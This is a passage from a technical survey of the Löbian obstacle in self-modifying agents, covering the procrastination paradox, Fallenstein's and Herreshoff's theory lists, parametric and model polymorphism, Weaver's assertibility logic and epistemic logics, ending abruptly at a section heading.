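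Löb's theorem rules out a consistent theory of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares add that such a theory would prove every action to be at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy. The button is still useful, because the informal reasoning depends on how much the agent trusts its successor and hardly at all on the details of formal proof. A probabilistic system that Christiano and others had proposed to avoid the Löbian obstacle turned out to have almost the same problem.

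If the agent uses ordinary set theory instead, the suggester cannot prove that waiting is safe, so the agent falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox. They conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. A solution that lets an agent trust its successors more is therefore not always better.

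### Why complete trust in the next theory leads to false beliefs

The paradox also affects lists in which no theory proves its own soundness. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms of PA but contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A theory that has only such models is false of the ordinary numbers, even if it is consistent. Yudkowsky's note is one of seven brief technical reports from a December 2013 workshop (MIRI, *7 new technical reports and a new paper*, 2013).

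A row of agents in front of the button shows why the theorem holds. Agent n uses the theory Tₙ, which proves that the next theory, Tₙ₊₁, is sound. Arithmetic must be able to define the list of theories, as it can for any list that a machine could use. Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will press it. To keep the argument short, we assume that the agents have unlimited time to search for proofs.

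1. Tₙ proves that agent n+1 either presses the button or leaves it alone because Tₙ₊₁ proves that some later agent will press it.
2. Tₙ also proves the soundness of Tₙ₊₁, so if agent n+1 leaves the button alone, some later agent does press it.
3. In either case, some agent after agent n presses the button. Tₙ has now proved this, so agent n leaves the button alone.

The argument applies to every n, so no agent presses the button. But each theory proves that some later agent will press it, so each theory is unsound.

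This also explains the false belief about ZF. In Herreshoff's list, T₀ proves that some later agent, say agent m, presses the button. But PA can carry out the three steps above for any number that passes the test in the axioms, so it proves that agent m does not press the button if m does not encode a contradiction in ZF. T₀ therefore proves that m does encode one. Replacing the ZF test with another would change the false belief, but the theorem shows that there would always be one.

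Designers therefore have to either give up full trust in the next theory or accept that the agents believe some false things. The natural choice is to limit the trust, provided enough remains to approve a successor.

### A sound list for goals about avoiding harm

Fallenstein's 2013 note does this with a small change to Herreshoff's axioms. Each Tₙ now has one special axiom in place of the infinite schema:

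(n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice, and either works here. Tₙ can again confirm the condition by calculation and conclude that the next theory is consistent. The proof above for Herreshoff's list, with consistency statements in place of soundness schemas, shows that all the new theories are consistent if ZFC is. This time they are also sound, because the only axiom that Tₙ adds to PA states that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is true. The note credits the work to Christiano and Fallenstein, building on Herreshoff, Jacob Hilton, Yudkowsky and others.

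Consistency is much weaker than soundness, but it is enough to guarantee the truth of one important class of theorems, those stating that every number has some property a computer can check. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. If such a statement is false, it has a counterexample, which PA can verify by calculation. So if Tₙ₊₁ proved a false statement of this kind, it would also refute that statement, since it includes PA, and would therefore be inconsistent. Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can also prove that any statement of this kind is true if Tₙ₊₁ proves it.

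Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", meaning that the world still exists at every time t. If a computer could in principle work out the state of the world at any time t, it could check, for any given t, whether the world still exists. An agent using T₀ can approve a successor using T₁ that acts only on proofs of this goal, and the sequence of successors can continue indefinitely.

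"Someone eventually presses the button" has a different form. It is true if the button is pressed at any time, so finding the button untouched at one particular time doesn't refute it. An agent in this list has no general reason to believe a successor's proof of such a statement, and the procrastination argument therefore stops at step 2. The agent avoids the paradox because it trusts its successors to avoid harm but not to get something done at an unspecified time.

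Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that add up rewards over time, giving later rewards less weight so that the total stays finite. Such an agent must prove that its action earns at least as much total reward as the fallback. They rewrote this comparison of two infinite sums as a statement about all pairs of times s and t. The reward from the action up to time s, plus the most that could still come after s, must be at least the reward from the fallback up to time t. If the rewards are computable, a computer can check each pair, so the trust available in Fallenstein's list covers the whole statement.

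Discounting also changes the button problem. If the reward begins only when someone presses the button, each delay slightly reduces the total discounted reward. Waiting forever is then worse than pressing now, so a sound theory cannot prove that it is just as good.

Later theories in the list are still weaker than earlier ones, since T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and T₁ does not. Fallenstein argued that the loss is limited. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which roughly describes how far the theory can extend the principle of induction. These ordinals can't increase along the list, and ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so they must eventually stop changing. From then on, all the agents' theories have similar mathematical strength. Fallenstein conjectured that even T₀ has the same ordinal as PA but had not had time to check.

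The list does not need set theory either. The note ends with a version in which the test is whether n encodes a contradiction in T₀ itself. This version is consistent if a much weaker series of theories is consistent: PA, PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on through the finite levels.

### Parametric polymorphism

The remaining construction keeps a single theory for all generations. Fallenstein proposed it in 2012, in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, as a solution to Professor Quirrell's game. The original proof had a problem, and Fallenstein posted a new attempt, thanking a reader. The construction is called "parametric polymorphism", a programming term for a function that runs the same code whatever type of input it receives. Here one proof covers every possible value of an unspecified number.

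The theory, T(κ), is PA with an additional symbol κ (kappa) that stands for some natural number. No axiom gives its value. For every formula φ, T(κ) has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1]).

The box refers to provability in T(κ) itself, and φ[κ−1] is the formula φ with κ−1 in place of κ. If κ is greater than zero and T(κ) proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ−1. When φ does not mention κ, the axiom is the ordinary soundness axiom with the added condition that κ is greater than zero.

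This is close to the forbidden soundness schema, but two differences keep it consistent. Trust in a proof requires κ to be greater than zero, which T(κ) does not prove, and the statement accepted from the proof has κ lowered by one. Someone outside the theory can show by induction that all its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for.

- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so every special axiom is true. The axioms of PA are true as well, and so are all the theorems.
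- Suppose all theorems are true when κ is n, and now let κ be n+1. The special axiom for φ says that if φ is a theorem, then φ is true with n in place of κ. This is what we have just supposed, so the axiom is true, and so are all the theorems.

This induction uses the notion of truth for arithmetic, which T(κ) cannot express. One can carry it out in set theory.

The agent also needs a goal that fits the theory. In Quirrell's game, every program counts as safe for zero steps. A program is safe for k+1 steps if it does not self-destruct on its turn and hands control only to programs that are safe for k steps. The agent plays like Fallenstein's earlier players, except that it searches the theorems of T(κ) and doubles the score only if it finds the theorem "the offered program is safe for κ steps".

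Suppose A1 follows this rule and Quirrell offers it an exact copy, A0. A1 has to prove in T(κ) that A0 is safe for κ steps.

1. If κ is 0, A0 is safe for κ steps by definition.
2. If κ is greater than 0, A0 still does not self-destruct, because its program never chooses that option.
3. If A0 hands control to some program q, it has found a proof in T(κ) that q is safe for κ steps.
4. By the special axiom, q is safe for κ−1 steps.
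5. A0 therefore does not self-destruct and hands control only to programs that are safe for κ−1 steps. This is what it means for A0 to be safe for κ steps.

The proof does not require A1 to predict which programs Quirrell will offer or what A0 will do with them. A1 approves A0 if the search is long enough to find this proof. A0 can approve another copy for the same reason.

Suppose κ is 2. For A0 to be safe for two steps, neither A0 nor the program q that it hands control to can self-destruct. A0 accepts q only if T(κ) proves that q is safe for κ steps. The special axiom lowers this number from 2 to 1, so A1 can conclude only that q is safe for one step. This is enough, because A0 has already used the other step. If κ were 3, A1 would need q to be safe for two steps, and the axiom would let A1 conclude that it is.

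This is why the decision rule counts steps. Each time an agent relies on another agent's proof, κ drops by one, but by then one step of the game has also passed. If the goal were "q never self-destructs", A1 could infer from A0's proof only that q never self-destructs if κ is greater than zero. This is weaker than what A0 had proved about q, so A1 could not approve A0 by the same rule.

The agent still takes account of what happens after κ steps. Suppose Quirrell offers a program that keeps control through some change in the rules, then self-destructs on its millionth turn. This program is safe for 999,999 steps but not for a million. Since everything T(κ) proves is true for every value of κ, T(κ) cannot prove that the program is safe for κ steps. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore rejects it, and any program the agent accepts is safe for any number of steps.

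### What the unknown number costs

We know that κ can be any number and that a program proved safe for κ steps is safe forever. The agent cannot conclude this, because it has to treat κ as one particular finite number whose value it does not know, and it cannot rule out zero. It can infer from the proof about A0 that A0 is safe for five steps if κ is at least five, but none of its axioms imply that κ is that large.

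Suppose the agent could do as we do and infer from any theorem about κ that the same is true of every number. When φ is 0 = 1, the special axiom becomes the statement that if κ is greater than zero, T(κ) is consistent. The new rule would let the agent put 1 in place of κ. Since 1 is greater than zero, the agent would have proved its own theory consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem the theory would be inconsistent.

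A designer also cannot tell the whole series of agents that κ is greater than a thousand. If that were an axiom of the theory whose proofs they all trust, the theory would again prove its own consistency. The first agent alone could have the extra axiom, but it could not pass the axiom on to its successors. The hierarchy T+1,000 has the same difficulty.

Because κ has no actual value, it would be even more awkward for an agent that weighs benefits against risks. Such an agent might have to decide how likely κ is to be 3 rather than 3 million, though that probability wouldn't describe any fact about the world. The model avoids this problem because its agents never compare probabilities and act only on what they can prove for an unspecified κ.

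Parametric polymorphism avoids the procrastination paradox. Its theorems are all true, so it can't prove that someone will press a button that nobody ever presses. The argument for putting off the press fails in the axiom when κ is 0, because an agent then has no reason to believe its successor's proof that someone will press the button later. A deadline does not change this. If T(κ) proves that someone will press the button within κ steps, that must also be true when κ is 0, so someone must press it now. An agent can still delegate the task to a machine with a timer, because it can prove directly that the machine will press the button at a specific step.

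Later work implemented a form of this construction in the proof assistant HOL. The construction is the tidiest theory of trust from these years, since parent and successor have the same axioms, the same rule and no false beliefs. But it replaces the goal with one about κ steps, and the agents never learn that the replacement makes no difference.

### The constructions compared

The table compares the constructions on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's four desiderata. It includes the two partial answers from the 2013 model: the finite hierarchy and the divided rule, which has a separate standard for building agents.

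| Construction | Indefinitely tiling trust | Coherent quantified belief | Reflective trust | Naturalistic trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite hierarchy, T+n down to T | No; it ends after n generations | Yes, if T is sound | Only in weaker theories | Yes, while the levels last |
| Divided rule | Yes | Yes, if T is sound | No; agents copy the theory without being able to prove it sound | No; agents fall under a separate rule |
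| Endless list without a condition | No; the theories are inconsistent | No | No; they prove everything | No |
| Herreshoff's list | Yes | No; agents clear each number but believe that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF | Full trust in the next theory, but not in their own | Yes, but on the basis of unsound theories |
| Fallenstein's sound list | Yes, for goals such as never causing harm | Yes | Only in the next theory, for statements that a single counterexample would refute | Yes, for the same goals |
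| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for safety over κ steps | Partly; no false beliefs, but no step from κ to every number | In their own theory, if κ > 0 and with κ lowered by one | Yes, if the goal counts steps up to κ |

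## Why logicians could take the problem up, and what they answered

By the end of 2014, the Löbian obstacle already had theoretical answers. Parametric polymorphism lets an agent hand control to an exact copy of itself in Professor Quirrell's game, and Fallenstein's sound list gives each agent a reason to approve the next one. MIRI still listed the obstacle as an open problem when it published its research programme that winter.

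### The problem as MIRI stated it in 2014 and 2015

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, describe six research topics that they thought would make it easier to build safe AI systems later. MIRI released the paper on 23 December 2014 with a short post, *Our new technical research agenda overview*. MIRI's web page for the full set of papers, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, presents the open problems as a guide for researchers who want to start working on alignment.

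Vingean reflection, one of the agenda's six topics, is divided into two questions. The first is how agents can reason reliably about smarter agents without working out in advance everything those agents would do. The second, which the agenda calls the Löbian obstacle, is how agents can become very confident in others that reason in a similar way without running into paradoxes of self-reference. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Existing verification tools could show that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. Checking the general's behaviour is a different kind of problem, because it has far more freedom to find strategies nobody expected.

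One practical reason given for studying the problem in formal logic is that engineers already use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. A machine might require a similar standard before a dangerous self-modification, even if it reasons with probabilities the rest of the time.

Soares and Fallenstein distinguish knowing exactly what problem a system should solve from knowing why a practical system solves it. Only the first is possible before such systems exist. In their example, Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a search through possible moves and replies, which made clear what perfect play would be, although no computer can complete the search. By this standard of progress, a solution to the Löbian obstacle has to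 supply concepts for judging practical designs, but it need not run on a real machine itself.

In January 2015 Fallenstein and Soares followed with a report devoted to this topic, *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not satisfy the Vingean principle. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base all their behaviour on proofs. They studied proofs because proofs seemed the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, and they hoped some of the insights would carry over to more realistic agents.

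The agenda leaves "reliably", "similar" and "very high confidence" undefined. What precision the problem had came from the 2013 model.

### What was exact and what stayed a matter of judgement

A logician could work on the 2013 model without knowing anything about AI. The model consists of a formal theory, a rule for acting and one inference that has to be justified, from "the successor has a proof that its action is safe" to "the action is safe". Löb's theorem explains why the obvious attempt to justify it fails. A proposed solution is a theory with a proof attached, so anyone with the training can check it, and a bad proposal can be decisively refuted. For example, the endless list of theories without a condition looked promising until a short argument showed that it was inconsistent.

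Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted a solution by "fundamental" means and regarded their own as merely "technical", but they gave no test for the difference. They objected that Herreshoff's agents believe ZF is inconsistent and that agents using κ do not know what κ is. These objections are clear, but someone designing a new construction cannot tell from them whether it will count as fundamental.

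A participant in a MIRI summer workshop described where this had led in the post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*. The existing constructions solved both of the example problems, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Nobody considered them the last word, yet the dissatisfaction was "insufficiently articulated". The workshop therefore looked for harder tests:

- **Imitation.** An agent faces a decision that takes a lot of computing. It sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, work out the decision and act, and it can prove that the copy acts only on proofs of safety. It would save time by doing the same. An agent that uses parametric polymorphism cannot justify this. The copy's proof covers κ steps, the observer can conclude only that the action is safe for κ−1 steps, and its own rule demands κ.
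- **The notebook.** An agent short of memory writes down that it has proved φ. A week later it reads the entry. It can conclude that φ is provable but not that φ is true, so it has to find the proof again.
- **Suicide.** An agent with a strict safety requirement examines its own program. If it cannot prove that it will be safe in future, it prefers to destroy itself. Agents in Herreshoff's list can escape by rewriting themselves to use the next theory, but they would want to do so every time they looked at their own code. Parametric polymorphism lets the agent remain as it is.

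Yudkowsky argued that parametric polymorphism passes the suicide test only technically. The agent trusts its later self because κ will have dropped by one by then, which is still a kind of modification. The writer of the post did not know how to state a stronger test that captured this objection.

The imitation test also had to be fixed. A commenter pointed out that if a reliable predictor announced that the agent was about to take some action, the agent would infer that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was. The post now requires the copy to have made the decision on its own. These tests are more exact than the word "fundamental", but people still had to argue about which ones a good solution should pass.

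### Weaver's four cases

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St Louis, responded to the 2013 paper within months. His *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) starts from a machine M that reasons in a theory T and may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. Weaver describes four situations in which M seems entitled to act but cannot.

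- An assistant that also reasons in T reports that it has proved A. M cannot act on the report alone. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it knows how the check will end.
- M proves that a proof of A exists and even has a method for writing it out, but the proof would be astronomically long.
- A states that every number has some property. M proves that, for each number, it could prove that the number has the property. It still cannot prove A.
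- M proves "A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Weaver credits Cameron Freer with suggesting this case.

A simple change of rule, letting □A permit any action that A permits, deals with the cases of the assistant and the long proof. It does not help with the statement about every number, because M may be unable to prove even □A there.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a theory could always pass from "each instance is provable" to the general statement. Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. The argument uses the property "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that every instance of this property is provable. If n encodes no such proof, a calculation confirms it. If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then pass to the general statement, it would prove its own consistency. One of the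 2013 desiderata, read most literally, is therefore impossible to satisfy, which came to light only because Weaver could state it exactly.

Two quick repairs also fail. The first is for M to strip every mention of provability from a theorem and act on what remains. This can turn a theorem into a false statement. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", which becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1". The second is for M to act on a single formula ψ equivalent to "A is true or ψ is provable", which is meant to cover proofs about proofs to any depth. T then proves □ψ → ψ, so by Löb's theorem it proves ψ, even if A is false. M could therefore take any action.

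### A theory that proves its own theorems assertible

Weaver borrows a notion from philosophy. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which in mathematics means a correct proof of any kind and not a derivation in one particular theory. He had written down axioms for this notion in 2011, before the tiling problem had reached print. Weaver writes it with a box, but since the box already stands for provability, let Wφ mean "φ is assertible" (W for "warranted"). His main principles are these:

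- φ → Wφ. Weaver calls this capture. Anyone who has a proof can recognise it as one.
- W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ), as for provability.
- W passes through "and", "or" and "every". For example, "every number has the property" is assertible exactly when each instance is assertible.

Weaver leaves out the reverse of capture, Wφ → φ, which he calls release. Accepting release would mean accepting that all proofs are sound, including those that use release, which he regards as circular. He also does not assume that every sentence containing W is either true or false.

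These omissions block a contradiction that self-reference would otherwise produce. A sentence L can state that L is not assertible. If L holds, then L is not assertible, but capture makes it assertible, so L is refuted. With release, WL would imply L, so L would not be assertible. That is what L states, so the theory would contradict itself. Without release, the reasoning stops once L is refuted.

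The full system, TW, adds to T the new predicate, its axioms, and induction for formulas that contain the predicate. It also has a jump axiom, which states that all the other axioms are assertible. Weaver's main theorem is that TW proves, as a single sentence, that every theorem of TW is assertible.

1. All the axioms apart from the jump axiom are assertible, by the jump axiom.
2. The jump axiom is itself assertible, by capture.
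3. Suppose a line ψ of a proof follows from two earlier lines, φ and φ → ψ. If both of these are assertible, so is ψ.
4. By induction along the proof, every line is assertible, including the last.

TW also proves that its own consistency is assertible. It can prove that, for every n, the statement "n does not encode a contradiction in TW" is provable and therefore assertible. In TW, if every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem because TW proves only that its consistency is assertible, not that it is consistent.

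The main theorem would show little by itself, since all the axioms for W still hold if W applies to every sentence. Weaver therefore proves a second theorem: if T is sound and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, TW proves neither φ nor Wφ nor WWφ, nor φ with any longer string of Ws in front. He defines in stages which sentences count as false. At stage 0, no sentence of the form Wφ counts as false. At each later stage, Wφ counts as false if φ did at the stage before. No axiom ever counts as false, and no inference leads from sentences that don't count as false to one that does, so TW proves no sentence that counts as false. A false sentence of arithmetic φ counts as false from stage 0, so Wφ does from stage 1 and WWφ from stage 2.

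T's soundness matters because if T is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, TW proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Weaver then gives M a new rule that whenever φ permits an action, Wφ permits it too. This settles all four cases. Anything provable is assertible, which covers the assistant's report and the long proof. If every instance of a general statement is provable, then every instance is assertible, and so is the general statement. And "A is true or A is provable" implies that A is assertible. M acts on the assertibility of A without ever concluding A. For sentences of arithmetic, an outside observer can conclude from the second theorem that this will not lead M into error.

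### Trusting one verdict and trusting all of them

In each of the four cases, M needs to rely on only one verdict about one sentence, but to delegate action it must affirm in advance that every judgement another agent might make is correct. Weaver treats delegation as a separate and harder problem, and his rule does not solve it. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* agrees. In the post's version of Weaver's proposal, an agent ignores any number of boxes in front of a sentence when it decides how to act. This solves the notebook problem, because reading the notebook only adds another box. The proposal fails the imitation test, because an agent watching its copy can prove that the copy relied on a proof with some number of boxes but cannot prove how many, and it also leaves the original Löbian obstacle in place.

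In practice, Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act. In the register example, A0 would search for the two numbers and report that it has proved 2 and 6 correct. A1 would then write them. A1 has to consider only one sentence at a time, and the new rule covers each. A self-modifying machine might therefore be allowed to rewrite some parts of its program, such as its theorem prover, but not others.

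This keeps much of the benefit of a better reasoner, since A1 need not predict what A0 will discover. But A1 must still control every action, so the proposal doesn't cover the case Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built their model for, in which the successor takes over. It also assumes a clear distinction between thinking and acting. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which that distinction was hard to maintain. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to make an oscillator, and it turned tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

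For agents that do act, Weaver uses an infinite sequence of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. Agent M₁ may act only if it has proved that the action leads to the goal G with κ₁ Ws in front of it. M₂ needs κ₂ Ws, and so on. M₁ must also be able to prove that M₂ will do something, unless an unsuccessful search is an acceptable outcome. M₁ can then approve M₂ as follows.

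1. M₂ acts only if it has a proof that its action leads to G with κ₂ Ws in front.
2. By the main theorem, whatever M₂ has proved is assertible, which puts one more W in front.
3. κ₂ + 1 is κ₁, so M₁ has proved exactly what its own rule requires.

No ordinary numbers form such a sequence, because they would have to count down forever. But a single proof can mention only finitely many of them, and ordinary numbers can fill any finite part of the sequence, so no contradiction arises. Weaver assumes without proof that his two theorems carry over to this larger system. As in parametric polymorphism, all the agents share one theory and an unspecified number drops by one with each generation, but here each agent follows a slightly different rule. Weaver describes the reasoning as nonstandard and thinks it unlikely that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

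### Does the agent need Peano arithmetic?

Some objections to the 2013 paper concerned its assumptions. In an online discussion, one reader proposed a version of the divided rule, conceded that the agents could then never improve their logic, and asked whether that was too serious a drawback. Another argued that an agent short of computing time should treat the unknown result of a calculation as a poker player treats hidden cards, an approach that would move away from using proofs altogether.

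Miëtek Bak's *On the Löbian obstacle* questions the choice of theory. Gödel's second theorem applies to theories that contain enough arithmetic, and Bak complains that MIRI's papers give no reason for considering only systems as strong as PA. He suggests strongly normalising systems, which include typed programming languages in which every program finishes. Many of these are also logics, in which programs serve as proofs. Bak wants such a system to be consistent, prove its own consistency and be practical for everyday programming, so that all the agents could share it.

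The question is fair, since the obstacle depends on the strength of T, which is an assumption of the model. Bak suggests candidates ranging from Gödel's System T to Thierry Coquand's calculus of constructions, but he does not show that any of them meets all three conditions. He was also unsure whether a proof of consistency was necessary. Such a proof might not be sufficient either, because A1 needs to know that A0's conclusions about its actions are true, and consistency alone guarantees this only for certain kinds of statement.

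### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists describe rational agents with logics that have a symbol for "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) shows that the most common of these logics break down if the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs.

In KD45, the standard logic of belief, Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Three of the logic's principles match the conditions in Löb's theorem: the agent believes every theorem of the logic, it believes what follows from its beliefs by "if … then", and if it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ (positive introspection). If the logic also has a self-referential sentence of the kind Löb used, his proof works with B in place of the box. KD45 also requires that the agent never believes a contradiction, which corresponds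 to a theory's proving its own consistency. As in Gödel's second theorem, it follows that the agent does believe a contradiction, so the logic with that sentence is inconsistent.

The standard logic of knowledge, S5, fares worse. It has the axiom Kφ → φ for every φ, where Kφ means "the agent knows φ", because only truths can be known. This axiom has the same form as the soundness schema, and with Löb's theorem it implies that the agent knows every sentence, true or false. Ahrenbach finds the same failure in Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge and in a combined system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann.

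A defender of these logics can exclude self-referential sentences, but Ahrenbach replies that people understand such sentences and that a model of human-like agents has to include them. He adds that game theorists already define common knowledge self-referentially. This point is weaker, because the definition of common knowledge does not produce the kind of sentence that Löb's proof requires.

Both of Ahrenbach's replacement logics drop positive introspection but keep the principles that knowledge is true, that the agent believes what it knows, and that it never believes a contradiction. In one logic, an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The other makes the slightly weaker assumption that such an agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger principle that agents believe they know whatever they believe, because it would bring back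 positive introspection.

The agent loses reliable access to its own state of mind, so it can believe φ without believing that it does, and know φ without knowing that it knows. This may suit a model of human beings, but it does not fit the agents of the 2013 model. Their counterpart of positive introspection is internal necessitation, □φ → □□φ, which a designer cannot remove without changing what counts as a proof.

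A more serious difficulty is that both replacements become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are added. Ahrenbach calls a logic "Löb-safe" if it lacks at least one of the conditions for Löb's theorem or permits contradictory beliefs, but this does not ensure that the logic stays consistent with such sentences. A short argument shows the inconsistency. Let μ be the sentence "the agent does not know μ".

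1. If the agent knows μ, then μ is true, because knowledge is true. But μ states that the agent does not know it. So the agent does not know μ.
2. Line 1 has established what μ states, so μ is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows μ, which contradicts line 1.

Logicians call this the knower paradox. It uses the principle that whatever is known is true (Kφ → φ) and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, but not positive introspection. Both replacement logics keep that principle and that rule. Ahrenbach mentions giving up Kφ → φ but leaves that to future work. In Weaver's system, the corresponding sentence, L, does not lead to a contradiction because he leaves out release.

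### Who took the problem up outside MIRI

Weaver's paper is the clearest case of a mathematician applying existing work to the problem. It was not wholly independent of MIRI, since he thanks the participants of its December 2013 workshop on reflection in logic. The US National Science Foundation partly funded the research. Ahrenbach wrote a manuscript that names no journal, and Bak posted a note on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the forum thread *Tiling Agents*, a contributor tried a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and described two of the solutions as very preliminary. Bak quotes a passage from the 2015 research priorities of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, that includes the difficulty.

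MIRI's own researchers also took the work to academic venues. Fallenstein and Soares presented parametric polymorphism, by then renamed model polymorphism, at the 2014 conference on Artificial General Intelligence in Quebec City. MIRI stressed that the 2014 paper had passed peer review when it replied to reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Those reviewers were assessing a later paper on an implementation in the proof assistant HOL. Ramana Kumar, a major contributor to HOL, had provided the theorem-proving expertise for that paper. MIRI added that an intern was attempting something similar in another formal language, and that it was advertising a full-time post for research on reflection in type theory.

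## Building the reflection principle in a proof assistant, 2015 to 2016

Parametric polymorphism began as a paper proof about hypothetical agents. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, then at the University of Cambridge, implemented a version of it in software. Kumar worked on theorem provers and programs that verify themselves, and this expertise happened to fit one problem on MIRI's 2014 agenda, according to their talk *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (2017). Few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Fallenstein thought researchers who worked only on the theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay.

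### A logic described inside itself

A proof assistant is a program in which a person writes definitions and proofs and the computer checks every step. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). HOL is stronger than PA and allows general statements about functions, sets and sets of sets as well as numbers. Every expression has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers". Types can contain variables, so a single definition of "list" covers lists of numbers, lists of functions and so on.

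The aim was to prove theorems of the form □φ → φ in HOL4. This requires two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which the user proves theorems. Inner HOL is the same logic described as data, in which formulas are trees of symbols. □φ means that the inner copy of φ is provable in inner HOL.

John Harrison formalised HOL inside itself in 2006. Kumar and three colleagues extended his work and proved that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of it, where a model assigns a set to each type and a member of its type's set to each expression. This result falls short of □φ → φ. Suppose inner HOL proves that 0 is not the successor of any number. Then in every model, the set assigned to "0" has a certain relation to the set assigned to "successor". Learning something about the actual number 0 requires a model in which these sets correspond to the actual number and function.

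Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds such a model for any given formula φ. It represents each object of outer HOL by its own set. Working upwards from the smallest parts of φ, it proves that the inner copy of each part has the matching meaning. It also repeats, inside the model, all the definitions that φ depends on. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, and because the meanings match, φ is also true outside it.

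Type variables caused the worst of the difficulties that the theory had not revealed. One definition of "list" has infinitely many instances, so the program cannot fix the meaning of every one. It handles only the finitely many instances that φ uses, and labels each representing set with its type to keep the sets distinct. The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and another 1,000 lines of proof.

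The program produces a theorem □φ → φ even when φ is a false statement, such as "1 is not the successor of any number". By Löb's theorem, HOL cannot prove such a theorem without help if it is consistent, so the construction needs an assumption that HOL does not prove.

### Inaccessible cardinals

The assumption is that a very large set exists. A cardinal is the size of a set, and set theorists call a cardinal strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

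- It is uncountable, which means larger than the set of natural numbers.
- If a set is smaller than this cardinal, the collection of all its subsets is smaller too.
- Combining fewer than this many sets, each smaller than the cardinal, never produces a set of this size.

The set of natural numbers meets the last two conditions, since taking all the subsets of a finite set, or combining finitely many finite sets, always gives another finite set. An inaccessible cardinal is too large to be built from smaller infinite sets in the same way. A set of this size is large enough to contain a model of ordinary set theory, and therefore a model of HOL. If ordinary set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because it would then prove its own consistency.

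With one inaccessible cardinal, outer HOL can trust inner HOL. But proofs in inner HOL may use only the ordinary axioms, so they cannot make the same assumption in order to trust a third system. If they are to assume one inaccessible cardinal, outer HOL must assume two, one larger than the other. In general, let I(n) stand for "there are n inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before". Fallenstein and Kumar show how to prove

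□(I(n) → φ) → (I(n+1) → φ).

If HOL proves φ from I(n), the assumption that n nested inaccessible cardinals exist, then φ is true provided that n+1 of them exist. The largest cardinal supplies the sets for a model of inner HOL. The other n are smaller and lie inside that model, so I(n) is true there, and so is φ.

For a fixed n, this is the finite hierarchy again, with inaccessible cardinals in place of layers of soundness axioms.

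### How model polymorphism adapts the unknown number

In the theory T(κ), an agent approves a program after proving that it is safe for κ steps, where κ is an unspecified number. The version in HOL, which Fallenstein and Kumar call model polymorphism, has an ordinary variable t in place of κ. Let Safe(t, v) mean that program v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. A program now has to come with a proof of this statement:

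for every t, if I(t), then Safe(t, v).

The variable t counts both the updates to come and the inaccessible cardinals that the proof may assume. Fallenstein and Kumar prove that if inner HOL has a proof of this statement for v, then

for every t, if I(t+1), then Safe(t, v).

Trusting the proof uses up one cardinal, just as trusting a proof in T(κ) lowers κ by one. The name "model polymorphism" comes from the proof of this theorem, which may build a slightly different model of HOL for each value of t.

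### An operating system that may rewrite itself

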